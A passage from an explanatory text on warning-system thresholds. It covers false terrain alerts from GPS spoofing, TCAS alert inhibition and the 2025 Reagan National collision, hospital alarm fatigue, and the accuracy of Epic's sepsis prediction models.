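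The recordings are less informative about trust. When pilots responded, they most often did so within two seconds, whether the voice said "pull up" or gave a milder alert. This is much faster than AOPA's 5.5 seconds, but each recording stops ten seconds after the alert, so it omits the slowest responses. The recordings also don't include the weather, so nobody can tell which of the crews that did nothing could see that they were safe. In 65% of the look-ahead cases, neither pilot was displaying the terrain map, which would have helped them judge the alert.

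### When the satellite position is false

The look-ahead function needs the airplane's position, and since about 2023 many airplanes have received false position data. Jamming drowns out satellite signals with radio noise. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position, altitude or time. Military forces are the main source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026).

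If a counterfeit GPS signal gives EGPWS a much lower altitude than the true one, the map may show terrain directly ahead of an airplane cruising at 35,000 ft, higher than any mountain on Earth. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, CNN) reports that pilots near conflict zones have increasingly heard "Terrain ahead. Pull up!" as a result. In December 2023 the cargo airline UPS warned its pilots that false alerts could occur during spoofing or at any time afterwards, because the false GPS altitude contaminates EGPWS. According to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (AIN, 2024), UPS added that blocking GPS updates to the flight management computer does not protect EGPWS, which uses the data separately.

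Raising the threshold would hardly help with spoofed positions. Ordinary false alerts often come from weak evidence, such as terrain that only just enters the envelope, but a spoofed position can produce the strongest evidence possible by making a mountain appear seconds away. Because this evidence is unrelated to the real terrain, the look-ahead function has a d′ of about zero for as long as the false position lasts. It can also miss real mountains, and IATA lists both missing and false "pull up" calls as possible consequences.

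Several organizations have measured the interference:

- IATA's flight data show that GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 57.1 in 2025, although the 2025 figure is provisional.
- Murphy (2026), in *GNSS RFI*, reports on 305,510 flights by Boeing 777s and 787s between June 2024 and May 2025. About 30% had symptoms of GPS interference, and 19% of those had position errors, which are a sign of spoofing.
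- Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, analyze later flights by the same two models, from August 2025 to January 2026. About 31% of the affected flights had signal loss, position errors and wrong dates or times together. Only 37% of this group landed with both GPS receivers fully recovered.

These figures count problems in GPS receivers, not false terrain warnings, for which there is no comparable rate. Murphy's percentages imply position errors on about 17,200 flights. If one in 42 of those flights had a false terrain warning, the rate for the whole group of 305,510 would be one in 750, the same as Mark I, which would undo the progress since the 1970s. The group is not typical of all airliners, since these are long-range airplanes that often pass near conflict zones.

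In its 2024 report, the GPS Spoofing Workgroup called the number of false alerts "astounding" and considered the degraded terrain warning its greatest safety concern. It found that the system does not work correctly after spoofing, even when the GPS signal has returned. The workgroup also saw crews coming to accept the risk as normal. A crew at cruising altitude can safely dismiss a terrain warning. But if the same system gives a warning two hours later, during a descent through cloud, the crew has to decide whether the warning is real or the result of a position that is still false.

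Obeying a false warning can also be dangerous. Murphy reports that a European task force ranked false EGPWS commands to climb as the most severe threat to the cockpit from satellite interference, because a sudden climb in busy airspace could bring an airplane close to others. The pilots in the 1970s survey had the same fear.

Jamming usually makes the loss of GPS more obvious, but a crew without a terrain warning has less protection. On May 14, 2026, a medical flight crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night. NPR's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) says that a military jamming exercise had knocked out its GPS. But according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S*, the investigators' preliminary report confirms that the military was jamming GPS in the area at the time but does not establish how far this contributed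 to the crash.

### Checking one source against another

Crews cannot be relied on to detect bad data by themselves. In the 1999 simulator study, de Muynck and Khatwa put errors into the terrain database, and in 70% of the runs the crew did not notice. None of the ten crews noticed that the researchers had moved a mountain under their departure route, although the paper charts showed it in the right place. Spoofing moves the airplane on the map instead of the mountain, but the crew has to notice the same kind of mismatch. The European aviation regulator's bulletin, EASA *SIB No. 2022-02R4*, notes that no specific cockpit alert identifies which kind of interference is occurring.

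Equipment can make some of these comparisons automatically. Boeing has installed software that compares GPS data with other measurements and can send the crew a message when they differ. Murphy points out that some onboard systems use satellite data with little or no checking, and that the existing checks were designed for failed signals, so nobody has measured how well they work against counterfeit ones. Boeing is also working on updates to GPS receivers and on making EGPWS more resilient. Longer-term options include satellite signals that receivers can authenticate and antennas that resist interference.

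Until such updates arrive, regulators and airlines rely mostly on procedures. IATA advises crews to check their position against ground-based radio beacons, inertial navigation and air traffic control, and to use conventional approaches that do not need satellites. It also asks air traffic services to maintain the ground-based altitude warning system that Loomis and Porter assessed in 1982. This warning system compares the pressure altitude an airplane reports with the minimum safe altitude for the area, so false GPS altitudes do not affect it. A controller still has to relay the warning by radio.

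Some guidance goes further and lets pilots silence the false alerts. *Suspected Spoofing*, from the avionics maker Garmin, says that pilots may inhibit nuisance terrain alerts. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup's narrower crew guidance (2024) recommends inhibiting the look-ahead function at cruising altitude if the airline has an approved procedure. At that height there is almost no terrain to hit, so the crew gives up very little protection. The risk comes later, if the crew forgets to restore the function before descending or restores it while the position is still wrong.

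## Switching alerts off by altitude, flight phase and configuration

Many warning systems automatically withhold an alert in certain conditions, however strong the evidence, much as a crew might silence terrain alerts by hand at cruising altitude. Designers call this inhibition. An inhibition is a threshold that changes with the context and, in some phases of flight, is too high for any evidence to trigger the alert.

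According to the cost formula in the first section, a system should alert when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_miss]

The base rate p, both costs and the quality of the evidence can all change during a flight. The quality of the evidence determines how often a dangerous situation produces a high enough likelihood ratio.

Suppose the first section's worked case describes an airliner well above the ground, where one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and d′ is 3. When the airliner descends to land, a needless climb means abandoning the landing, so suppose a false alarm now does 20 times as much harm. Suppose also that turning traffic and aircraft waiting beside the runway reduce d′ to 2. The table gives the best threshold for each set of numbers, and for a better detector near the ground. One unit of harm is the harm done by a false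 alarm well above the ground.

| | Well above the ground | Near the ground | Near the ground, better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Likelihood ratio required | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Best threshold | 2.27 | 3.65 | 3.27 |
| Hit rate | 77% | 5% | 40% |
| False alarms per million situations | 11,700 | 130 | 550 |
| Total cost with the system | 34,900 | 97,700 | 71,400 |
| Total cost without it | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

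Near the ground, the weaker detector catches one danger in 20 and reduces the total cost by only 2%, so switching it off loses almost nothing. Leaving its threshold at 2.27 would raise the total cost to about 295,000 units, nearly three times the total with no system. If better evidence restores d′ to 3, alerts are worth giving again, and continuing to inhibit them would be a mistake.

The best threshold is infinite when an alert can do no good. If the crew has no time to act, or if the only possible response is as dangerous as the threat, a miss is no worse than a hit, so C_miss is zero and no amount of evidence justifies an alert.

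### Rules in the cockpit

As an airplane nears the ground, TCAS turns off its types of alert one by one. The heights in the table come from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

| Alert | Approximate height above ground below which it stops |
|---|---|
| Instruction to descend faster | 1,450 ft |
| Instruction to descend | 1,100 ft |
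| All resolution advisories | 1,000 ft (900 ft when descending, 1,100 ft when climbing) |
| Spoken "traffic, traffic" | 500 ft (400 ft when descending, 600 ft when climbing) |

TCAS turns off descend advisories first because descending also risks hitting the ground. From 1,100 ft, an airplane descending at 1,500 ft per minute would reach the ground in 44 seconds. ACAS X can also discourage low descents more gradually by adding penalties during flight, but its airliner version keeps the TCAS height limits.

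Engineers set the limit on all resolution advisories for a different reason. At the time, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger advisories in aircraft about to land. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, describes the limit as a tradeoff to minimize nuisance alerts. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so TCAS could now exclude many of these false threats, but according to the NTSB, nobody has adjusted the heights.

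During take-off, the main concern is that a warning could startle the crew into braking at high speed. Airbus airliners hold back most warnings from 80 knots on the runway until 1,500 ft, although an engine fire still triggers one. Many Boeing types hold back cautions from 80 knots to about 400 ft. Beyond a certain speed, the airplane can no longer stop on the runway, so a warning about a minor fault can't usefully prompt the crew to stop. Delaying the warning usually does little harm because the fault will still be there a minute later, but a collision warning can't be delayed.

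Terrain warnings can depend on configuration. Mode 4 of the older system stops alerting once the crew has set the gear and flaps for landing, because this is evidence that they are approaching the ground intentionally.

Crews can also suppress alerts manually. A switch position called "TA ONLY" turns off resolution advisories and leaves the traffic alerts on. Pilots may use it after an engine failure, for example, when the airplane might not be able to climb as instructed. Most airliners also have a switch for silencing the flap warning when a fault forces the crew to land with the flaps partly extended. These switches let pilots act on information the system lacks, but pilots have to remember to restore the alerts afterwards.

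### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of January 29, 2025, American Airlines Flight 5342, a regional jet, was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. An Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying down the Potomac River on a published helicopter route. They collided about 300 ft above the river, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

The controller had asked the jet's crew to switch to runway 33, whose approach crosses the helicopter route. The NTSB reconstructed the last two minutes from radar data and the aircraft's recorders.

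| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away. The crew reports seeing it and asks to keep clear by sight, which the controller approves. |
| 26 | A conflict alert starts on the controller's display. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
| 19 | TCAS gives the jet's crew a spoken "traffic, traffic" at 448 ft. The aircraft are about one nautical mile apart. |
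| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter presses the transmit switch and blocks most of the message. |
| 15 | The helicopter crew again reports traffic in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation. |
| 1 | The jet's crew pulls up sharply. |

At 448 ft, the jet was too low for the traffic alert to progress to a resolution advisory as the threat grew, as it would have above 900 ft. The jet was also close to the altitude below which the alert is no longer spoken. It was descending at about 8 ft a second, so an alert six seconds later would have appeared only as text on a display.

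The airline told its pilots to look for the other aircraft after a traffic alert, and not to maneuver on the alert alone. The alert did not indicate where the other aircraft was, so they would first have had to check a display. The captain was turning onto the final approach, and the first officer was monitoring the approach and had to watch an airplane taking off from another runway. For nine seconds after the alert, the helicopter was probably indistinguishable from the city lights behind it.

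The lack of a resolution advisory after the traffic alert could also have misled a crew. At higher altitudes, it means that the threat does not meet TCAS's criteria for a maneuver, but below 900 ft TCAS issues no resolution advisories, whatever the threat. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots about the limits, and only one knew the height at which resolution advisories stop. In Meyer's terms, the other four could have relied on a silence that carried no information. The cockpit recording does not show whether the crew of Flight 5342 did so.

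The controller's conflict alert was working, but it sounded so often that it can be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions from the previous half hour. It also looked and sounded the same whether the conflict was mild or severe. The controller took about six seconds to respond, partly because of an exchange with another helicopter. The NTSB recommended grading these alerts by severity.

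The NTSB listed the limitations of both aircraft's alerting systems as a contributing factor. It mainly blamed the FAA's placement of the helicopter route so close to a runway approach, the agency's failure to act on warnings about the risk, and an overreliance on pilots to keep apart by sight.

### What a lower limit would have done

MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment and height limits. It ran each version at least 100 times with varying sensor errors and counted near mid-air collisions. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts and obeyed resolution advisories after five seconds.

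| Equipment | Lowest height for the jet's resolution advisories | Fall in the risk of a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS in the jet | 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa in the jet | 300 ft | More than 90% |
| TCAS in the jet, ACAS Xr in the helicopter | Unchanged | More than 50% |

With its current limits, ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew a traffic alert eight seconds earlier than TCAS but no resolution advisory. The newer logic alone would therefore have left the crew looking for a helicopter they could hardly see. Most of the simulated benefit comes from lowering the limit, and the newer logic adds to it.

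ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, is still in development. The simulated design stops alerting below 200 ft, which prevented an alert in some runs. Lincoln Laboratory expects a much larger benefit if the limit is lowered to 100 ft.

The Black Hawk's pilots also carried tablets with an app that can display traffic. The NTSB calculated that the app could have announced the jet's direction and distance 48 seconds before the collision. The app gives no spoken alerts below 250 ft, and the helicopter was only 9 ft above that. But the crew's helmets could not receive the app's audio, and Army pilots said they had no time to look at the tablets when flying low.

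These simulations are good evidence that an advisory could have prevented this collision. They do not show how often a lower limit would cause needless advisories, because they cover only one encounter, which ended in a collision. They also assume that the crew responds as instructed, which few crews did in the Boston data described earlier.

### Lives saved against abandoned landings

The best argument for lowering the limit is that the original justification for it has weakened. Transponders can now identify aircraft on the ground, and ACAS X handles uncertain evidence better than TCAS. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20% and reduced alerts by 65%. It also thinks the crew of Flight 5342 would probably have obeyed an advisory, since the airline trained its pilots to follow one even against a controller's instructions.

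The argument against also rests on crews having to obey the alert. A crew that gets a climb instruction at 400 ft has to abandon its landing, whether the alert is true or false. The airplane then has to rejoin a busy stream of arrivals, which gives the controller more work and brings the airplane near other aircraft again. Katz and colleagues note that TCAS already gives many nuisance alerts in dense airspace around airports, especially where pilots keep apart by sight.

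A traffic alert during an approach can disrupt the landing, even if the alert is false. The NTSB had two airline crews fly the approach to runway 33 in a simulator and told them to look for traffic for five seconds after the alert. One captain ended up too high while searching and abandoned the approach. Both pilots in that crew rated their workload 7 out of 10, a level they considered intolerable. Two crews are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

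A rough calculation shows that the rate of needless advisories matters most. Suppose US airlines make 10 million landings a year and a lower limit would prevent one collision in 20 years. If one landing in 10,000 brought a needless advisory, there would be 20,000 for each collision prevented. If preventing a collision is worth $1 billion, the lower limit would be worthwhile as long as a needless advisory cost less than $50,000 on average, including any accidents it caused. An abandoned landing usually costs far less than that. But if one landing in 100 brought a needless advisory, the break-even cost would fall to $500, and the lower limit would probably do more harm than good.

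Whether an advisory is needless also depends on the airspace. A helicopter flying along the river's eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 ft would have been about 75 ft below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. That is close enough vertically for a near mid-air collision. Advisories in these encounters would have disrupted many landings, but it would be hard to call them false. They might also have shown the FAA that the route was dangerous.

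The NTSB recommended that the FAA first evaluate lower limits for traffic alerts and resolution advisories in ACAS Xa and, if they prove safe, require airlines to install the modified system. This is reasonable because the simulations measured the benefit in only one encounter, and setting the limit also requires knowing the false alarm rate.

### Rules and bills since the collision

In March 2025 the FAA removed the section of the helicopter route near the airport from its charts, which reduced the base rate of dangerous encounters there regardless of the equipment on board. Adopting new equipment has taken longer. *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (Castle, 2012) predicted that airlines would adopt ACAS X voluntarily because it would give fewer unnecessary alerts. No airliner was using ACAS X when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. One obstacle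 was that Boeing and Airbus would not install a system they could not certify in Europe, where regulators accepted the standard only in March 2025. The NTSB now wants the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft.

Congress has concentrated on a different technology, ADS-B. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their position, and aircraft with ADS-B In can receive these broadcasts and show pilots the traffic. US rules already require most aircraft in busy airspace to have ADS-B Out. Since 2008, the NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026).

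In the NTSB's simulation, a cockpit system using ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. The first alert would have been "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", and the pilots would have known where to look. But the system gives no instructions to maneuver, so the crew would still have had to find the helicopter against the city lights. Alerts this early would presumably also sound for many helicopters that pass safely.

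The Senate unanimously passed its bill, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. That month the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, objected to a defense bill's clause on military helicopter training flights around Washington. AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision* reports that the clause relied on warnings compatible with TCAS, and that Homendy pointed out that TCAS inhibits its advisories during low descents. The clause's safeguard would therefore have been weakest at low altitude, where the collision happened.

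The House passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act, in 2026. As introduced, it required only an evaluation of whether lower height limits were feasible, which a committee would consider when advising the FAA. The NTSB told lawmakers that this did not fully implement its recommendations. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) reports that an Army investigation added to the pressure in October by finding "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management".

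On November 17, 2026, leaders from both chambers of Congress announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on aircraft that must have ADS-B Out. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that they had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft. Senator Ted Cruz hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year. The requirement would give crews earlier and clearer traffic alerts but would not by itself lower the height at which resolution advisories stop.

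### A miss by design

Inhibiting an alert means choosing to miss every danger of a certain type, and that choice is only as good as its assumptions about the surroundings. The TCAS limit made sense if aircraft on the ground looked like threats, if few other aircraft crossed below a landing airplane, and if controllers or pilots would spot those that did. At Reagan National, technology had made the first assumption out of date, and the helicopter route undermined the other two.

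A single height limit for every airport also does not account for differences in the base rate. Suppose that, in the example at the start of this section, danger near the ground is ten times as common at one airport. With the weaker detector, the best threshold there falls from 3.65 to 2.50, and the hit rate rises from 5% to 31%. Inhibiting the alert would then be a serious loss at this airport, although it makes almost no difference at most others.

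Designers can lose fewer true alerts by making the inhibition narrower. Ignoring only aircraft that report being on the ground removes one cause of false alarms, whereas ignoring all aircraft below 900 ft also removes true alarms. Similarly, the version of ACAS X for parallel approaches changes the alerting rules for only one neighboring aircraft.

An inhibited system normally leaves no record of the alerts it withheld, so nobody learns of its misses until an accident. Engineers could have the system calculate and record the advisories without announcing them. Because no pilot would have responded to these advisories, the recordings would also show which were unnecessary. A few months of data from busy approaches would give the FAA a much better estimate of how many landings a lower limit would disrupt.

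## Hospital monitors and alarm fatigue

A bedside monitor in an intensive care unit measures heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when any one of them stays outside its limit for a few seconds. The limits are tight to avoid missing a patient who is deteriorating. Washing a patient or clearing an airway disturbs the readings, but the monitor usually goes on sounding alarms while a nurse does this, whereas an airliner withholds some alerts during take-off and landing. The alarms from many beds reach the same few nurses.

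False alarms add up across measurements and beds. Suppose a patient's monitors have ten alarm limits, and each gives one false alarm every five hours. That rate would be tolerable from a single limit, but together the ten produce two false alarms an hour, and a nurse with two such patients hears 48 in a 12-hour shift. Staff may then become desensitized and respond late or not at all, which hospitals call alarm fatigue.

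### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time. Their monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages because the hospital had restricted sound to the alarms it considered clinically important. The other 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

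Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types against the recorded signals, and found that 88.8% were false.

| Alarm | Number | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers without pumping) | 158 | 68% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 33% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 13% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 12% |
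| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a similar rhythm at 50 to 100 beats a minute) | 4,361 | 5% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 3% |

A single patient produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too. The nurse scientists judged only the alarms, not the hours between them, so the study gives the posterior probability that an alarm is true but not the hit rate, which is the share of real events that set off an alarm.

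Many of the true alarms did not require treatment either. Guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm in hospital. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, the duration at which the guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 episodes, which occurred in six patients, were life-threatening.

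In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues separated these two problems at a children's hospital. They called an alarm valid if it correctly reflected the child's condition, and actionable if it also led, or should have led, to an intervention or a consultation at the bedside. In intensive care, 76% of alarms were valid but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, 39% were valid and 1% actionable. Most of the unneeded alarms in intensive care were therefore nuisance alerts, which even a perfect sensor would have given.

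### Slower responses and missed alarms

Bonafide and colleagues also filmed 36 nurses to measure how quickly they responded to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. In intensive care, the estimated response time was 2.8 minutes when the same patient had produced fewer than 30 nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. It was 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79 alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the estimated time rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes.

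This fits the cry wolf effect seen in laboratory experiments, but the study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. A patient who sets off 80 alarms may also have a busier nurse. Nurses may also be quite good at telling which alarms matter. In a research summary from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the average response time was seven minutes for all alarms but under one minute for actionable ones.

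In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a less severe one. They estimated that another 100 alarms an hour would add about 21 seconds for less severe alarms and less than one second for severe ones. These results suggest that a heavy alarm load mainly delays the response to alarms that sound unimportant, although staff can confirm an alarm on the monitor without treating the patient.

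Alarm fatigue can be fatal when an alarm sounds less important than it is. Drew and colleagues describe a death in 2010 at a prestigious US hospital, where a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, have attributed other fatal incidents to alarm fatigue. Because these investigations start from a death, they establish that alarm fatigue can kill but not how often it does.

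### Wider limits

Blood oxygen alarms are among the most common, and hospitals can simulate new settings on old recordings. In *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* (2015), Welch, Kanter and colleagues, who worked for a company that makes monitors, did this for 3,430 patients on general wards. The table shows how many low-oxygen alarms there would be per patient per day, depending on the limit and how long the reading must stay below it before an alarm sounds.

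| Oxygen limit | 20-second delay | 30-second delay | 40-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 28.8 | 22.8 | 17.5 |
| 87% | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 85% | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 83% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Lowering a pulse oximeter's oxygen saturation limit by two percentage points removes about 60% of the alarms, while doubling the alarm delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes about 40%. Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) simulated both changes together on 962 patient records in *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*. A limit of 88% with a 25-second delay gave 62% fewer alarms than a limit of 90% with a 15-second delay. McGrath, Perreard and colleagues (2022) tested a much lower limit on data from general wards. Lowering the limit from 88% to 80% removed 88% of the alarms, and a 15-second delay removed 71% of those that remained.

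None of these figures measures how many deteriorating patients staff would miss or reach too late with the new settings. Adding a delay postpones an alarm by a known number of seconds, but the effect of widening a limit depends on how fast the patient declines. Lowering the oxygen saturation limit from 90% to 86% postpones the alarm by four minutes if saturation falls by one point a minute, but by only 12 seconds if it falls by one point every three seconds.

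A limit can also be right in one part of a hospital and wrong in another. *A critical assessment of monitoring practices, patient deterioration, and alarm fatigue* reports that when hospitals began using continuous oxygen monitors on general wards in 1999, they kept the 90% limit from intensive care. Ward patients move around more, which disturbs the sensor and causes false alarms. Many also briefly stop breathing in their sleep and then recover by themselves, which causes true alarms that need no response. As with the early HIV tests, nobody had adjusted the threshold for the new population.

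### What a 19-second delay buys

*Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU* (Pierson, 2009) summarizes a study in which University of Utah researchers sat in the rooms of ventilated patients for 200 hours and logged 1,214 alarms, about six an hour. Staff acted on 280 of the alarms within five minutes and took no action on the other 934. Half of the alarms lasted 17 seconds or less.

Delaying each alarm until the problem had lasted 19 seconds would remove 67% of the 934 alarms that staff did not act on, or about 626. A 14-second delay would remove 51%, or about 476. If all 280 alarms that staff acted on lasted longer than 19 seconds, the 19-second delay would leave 588 alarms instead of 1,214, or about three an hour, and staff would act on 48% of them instead of 23%.

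The delay makes every remaining alarm sound 19 seconds later. In the children's intensive care unit, nurses outside the room took a median of 3.3 minutes to respond, so the delay would add about a tenth. This would be offset if hearing half as many alarms made nurses respond 19 seconds faster. The filmed nurses' response times differed by minutes, although workload may explain part of that.

The delay helps separate false alarms from real ones because the effect of a loose sensor or a cough usually passes within seconds, while that of a failing lung persists. But 19 seconds is a long time when the heart has stopped, and Pierson suggests that alarms for asystole or a halt in breathing should sound at once.

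In Drew and colleagues' data, requiring ventricular tachycardia to last ten seconds before the alarm sounds would have removed 143 of the 168 true alarms, nearly all for episodes that needed no treatment. Requiring 30 seconds would have left only the 12 emergencies, but those patients would have been in cardiac arrest for half a minute before anyone heard an alarm. Drew and colleagues reject the longer delay for that reason.

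Fewer alarms may not be enough to cure alarm fatigue. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) tried new default settings and staff training in one intensive care unit and found them insufficient, as reported in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025), from the Charité hospital in Berlin, it is unknown whether removing nonactionable alarms reduces fatigue. Response times can also improve by other means. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (2026), they fell by 15% to 23% among nurses who received a simple reminder of good alarm practice.

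### Limits fitted to the patient

One patient in Drew and colleagues' study had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the standard limit of 130. The monitor gave 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which staff already knew about. Together these came to 211 an hour for six days. A nurse could have prevented most of them by raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message.

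Fitting the limit to each patient can also improve discriminability (d′), because differences between patients no longer add to the spread of harmless readings. Suppose that healthy patients' average heart rates have a standard deviation of 15 beats a minute, that each patient's rate varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 8, and that a dangerous change adds 40 beats. With one limit for all patients, harmless readings have a standard deviation of √(15² + 8²) = 17, so d′ is 40/17, or about 2.4. If each reading is compared with the patient's own average, the standard deviation is only 8 and d′ is 40/8 = 5. If readings are normally distributed and the hit rate is held at 95%, the false alarm rate falls from 24% of harmless readings to about 0.04%.

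Hospitals could start by adjusting the limits for very few patients. In Lansdowne and colleagues' simulation, a tenth of the patients caused 57% of the oxygen alarms at the 90% limit. However, the same patient often had many alarms in some hours and none in others, so someone has to keep revising the limits. If treatment brought the heart rate in the example above down to 90, a limit of 150 would be too high. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor should prompt the nurse to widen a limit and to restore it later.

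### Combining signals

A heart monitor with five electrodes records seven views of the heart's electrical activity, called leads. In an example from Drew and colleagues, six leads showed what looked like a dangerous rhythm, and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. They think the patient was probably doing something like brushing teeth with the right hand, because the seventh lead was the only one that did not use the right arm's electrode. The bedside display showed only two of the other leads, so a nurse looking at the screen could easily have believed the alarm.

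A heartbeat was visible in at least one lead during 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms. If software could detect these heartbeats and silence the false alarms without silencing any true ones, the share of alarms that were true would rise from 33% to about 84% for asystole and from 12% to about 69% for pauses. This would be a gain in discriminability, like the one from adding the terrain map to aircraft. But Drew and colleagues did not test such software, and it might classify electrical noise as a heartbeat in a patient whose heart had stopped.

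The same tradeoff affects how large a signal must be to count as a heartbeat. Under the US standard, monitors should ignore anything below 0.15 millivolts, so that they do not count faint activity in the upper chambers as heartbeats when the lower chambers have stopped. Manufacturers often choose a higher threshold, such as 0.5 millivolts. This makes monitors less likely to miss an asystole, but it causes false asystole alarms in patients with weak signals, including the patient who accounted for 45% of the alarms in the study.

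### Predicting sepsis

Bedside limits detect changes that have already happened, while newer software is designed to predict them. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common target because early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

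*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays, so an alert less than doubled the odds of sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined several external tests of the model and found an average area under the ROC curve of 0.65. This area is the probability that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random scores would give 0.5. If the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, 0.65 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5.

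In 2022, Epic released a revised model that hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, or a d′ of roughly 1.3 to 2.0. To compare the hospitals, they set each one's threshold to give a hit rate of 60%.

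| Health system | Score threshold | Visits with sepsis | False alarm rate | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

At the same hit rate, only 7% to 14% of the visits flagged by the original model involved sepsis. MetroHealth's base rate was less than half of Michigan's, but a larger share of its alerts were true because the model was much better at separating patients with sepsis from those without it. The thresholds also differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's.

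The table counts each visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If an alert counts as true only when sepsis begins within the next 12 hours, staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each true one. At five minutes per check, that is two to three hours of work per true alert. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues point out that it does not make them more accurate.

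Two features of the study may make the model look better than it is. Staff saw the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to identify sepsis, so an alert could count as correct partly because staff acted on it. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers the hit rate there from 60% to 42%.

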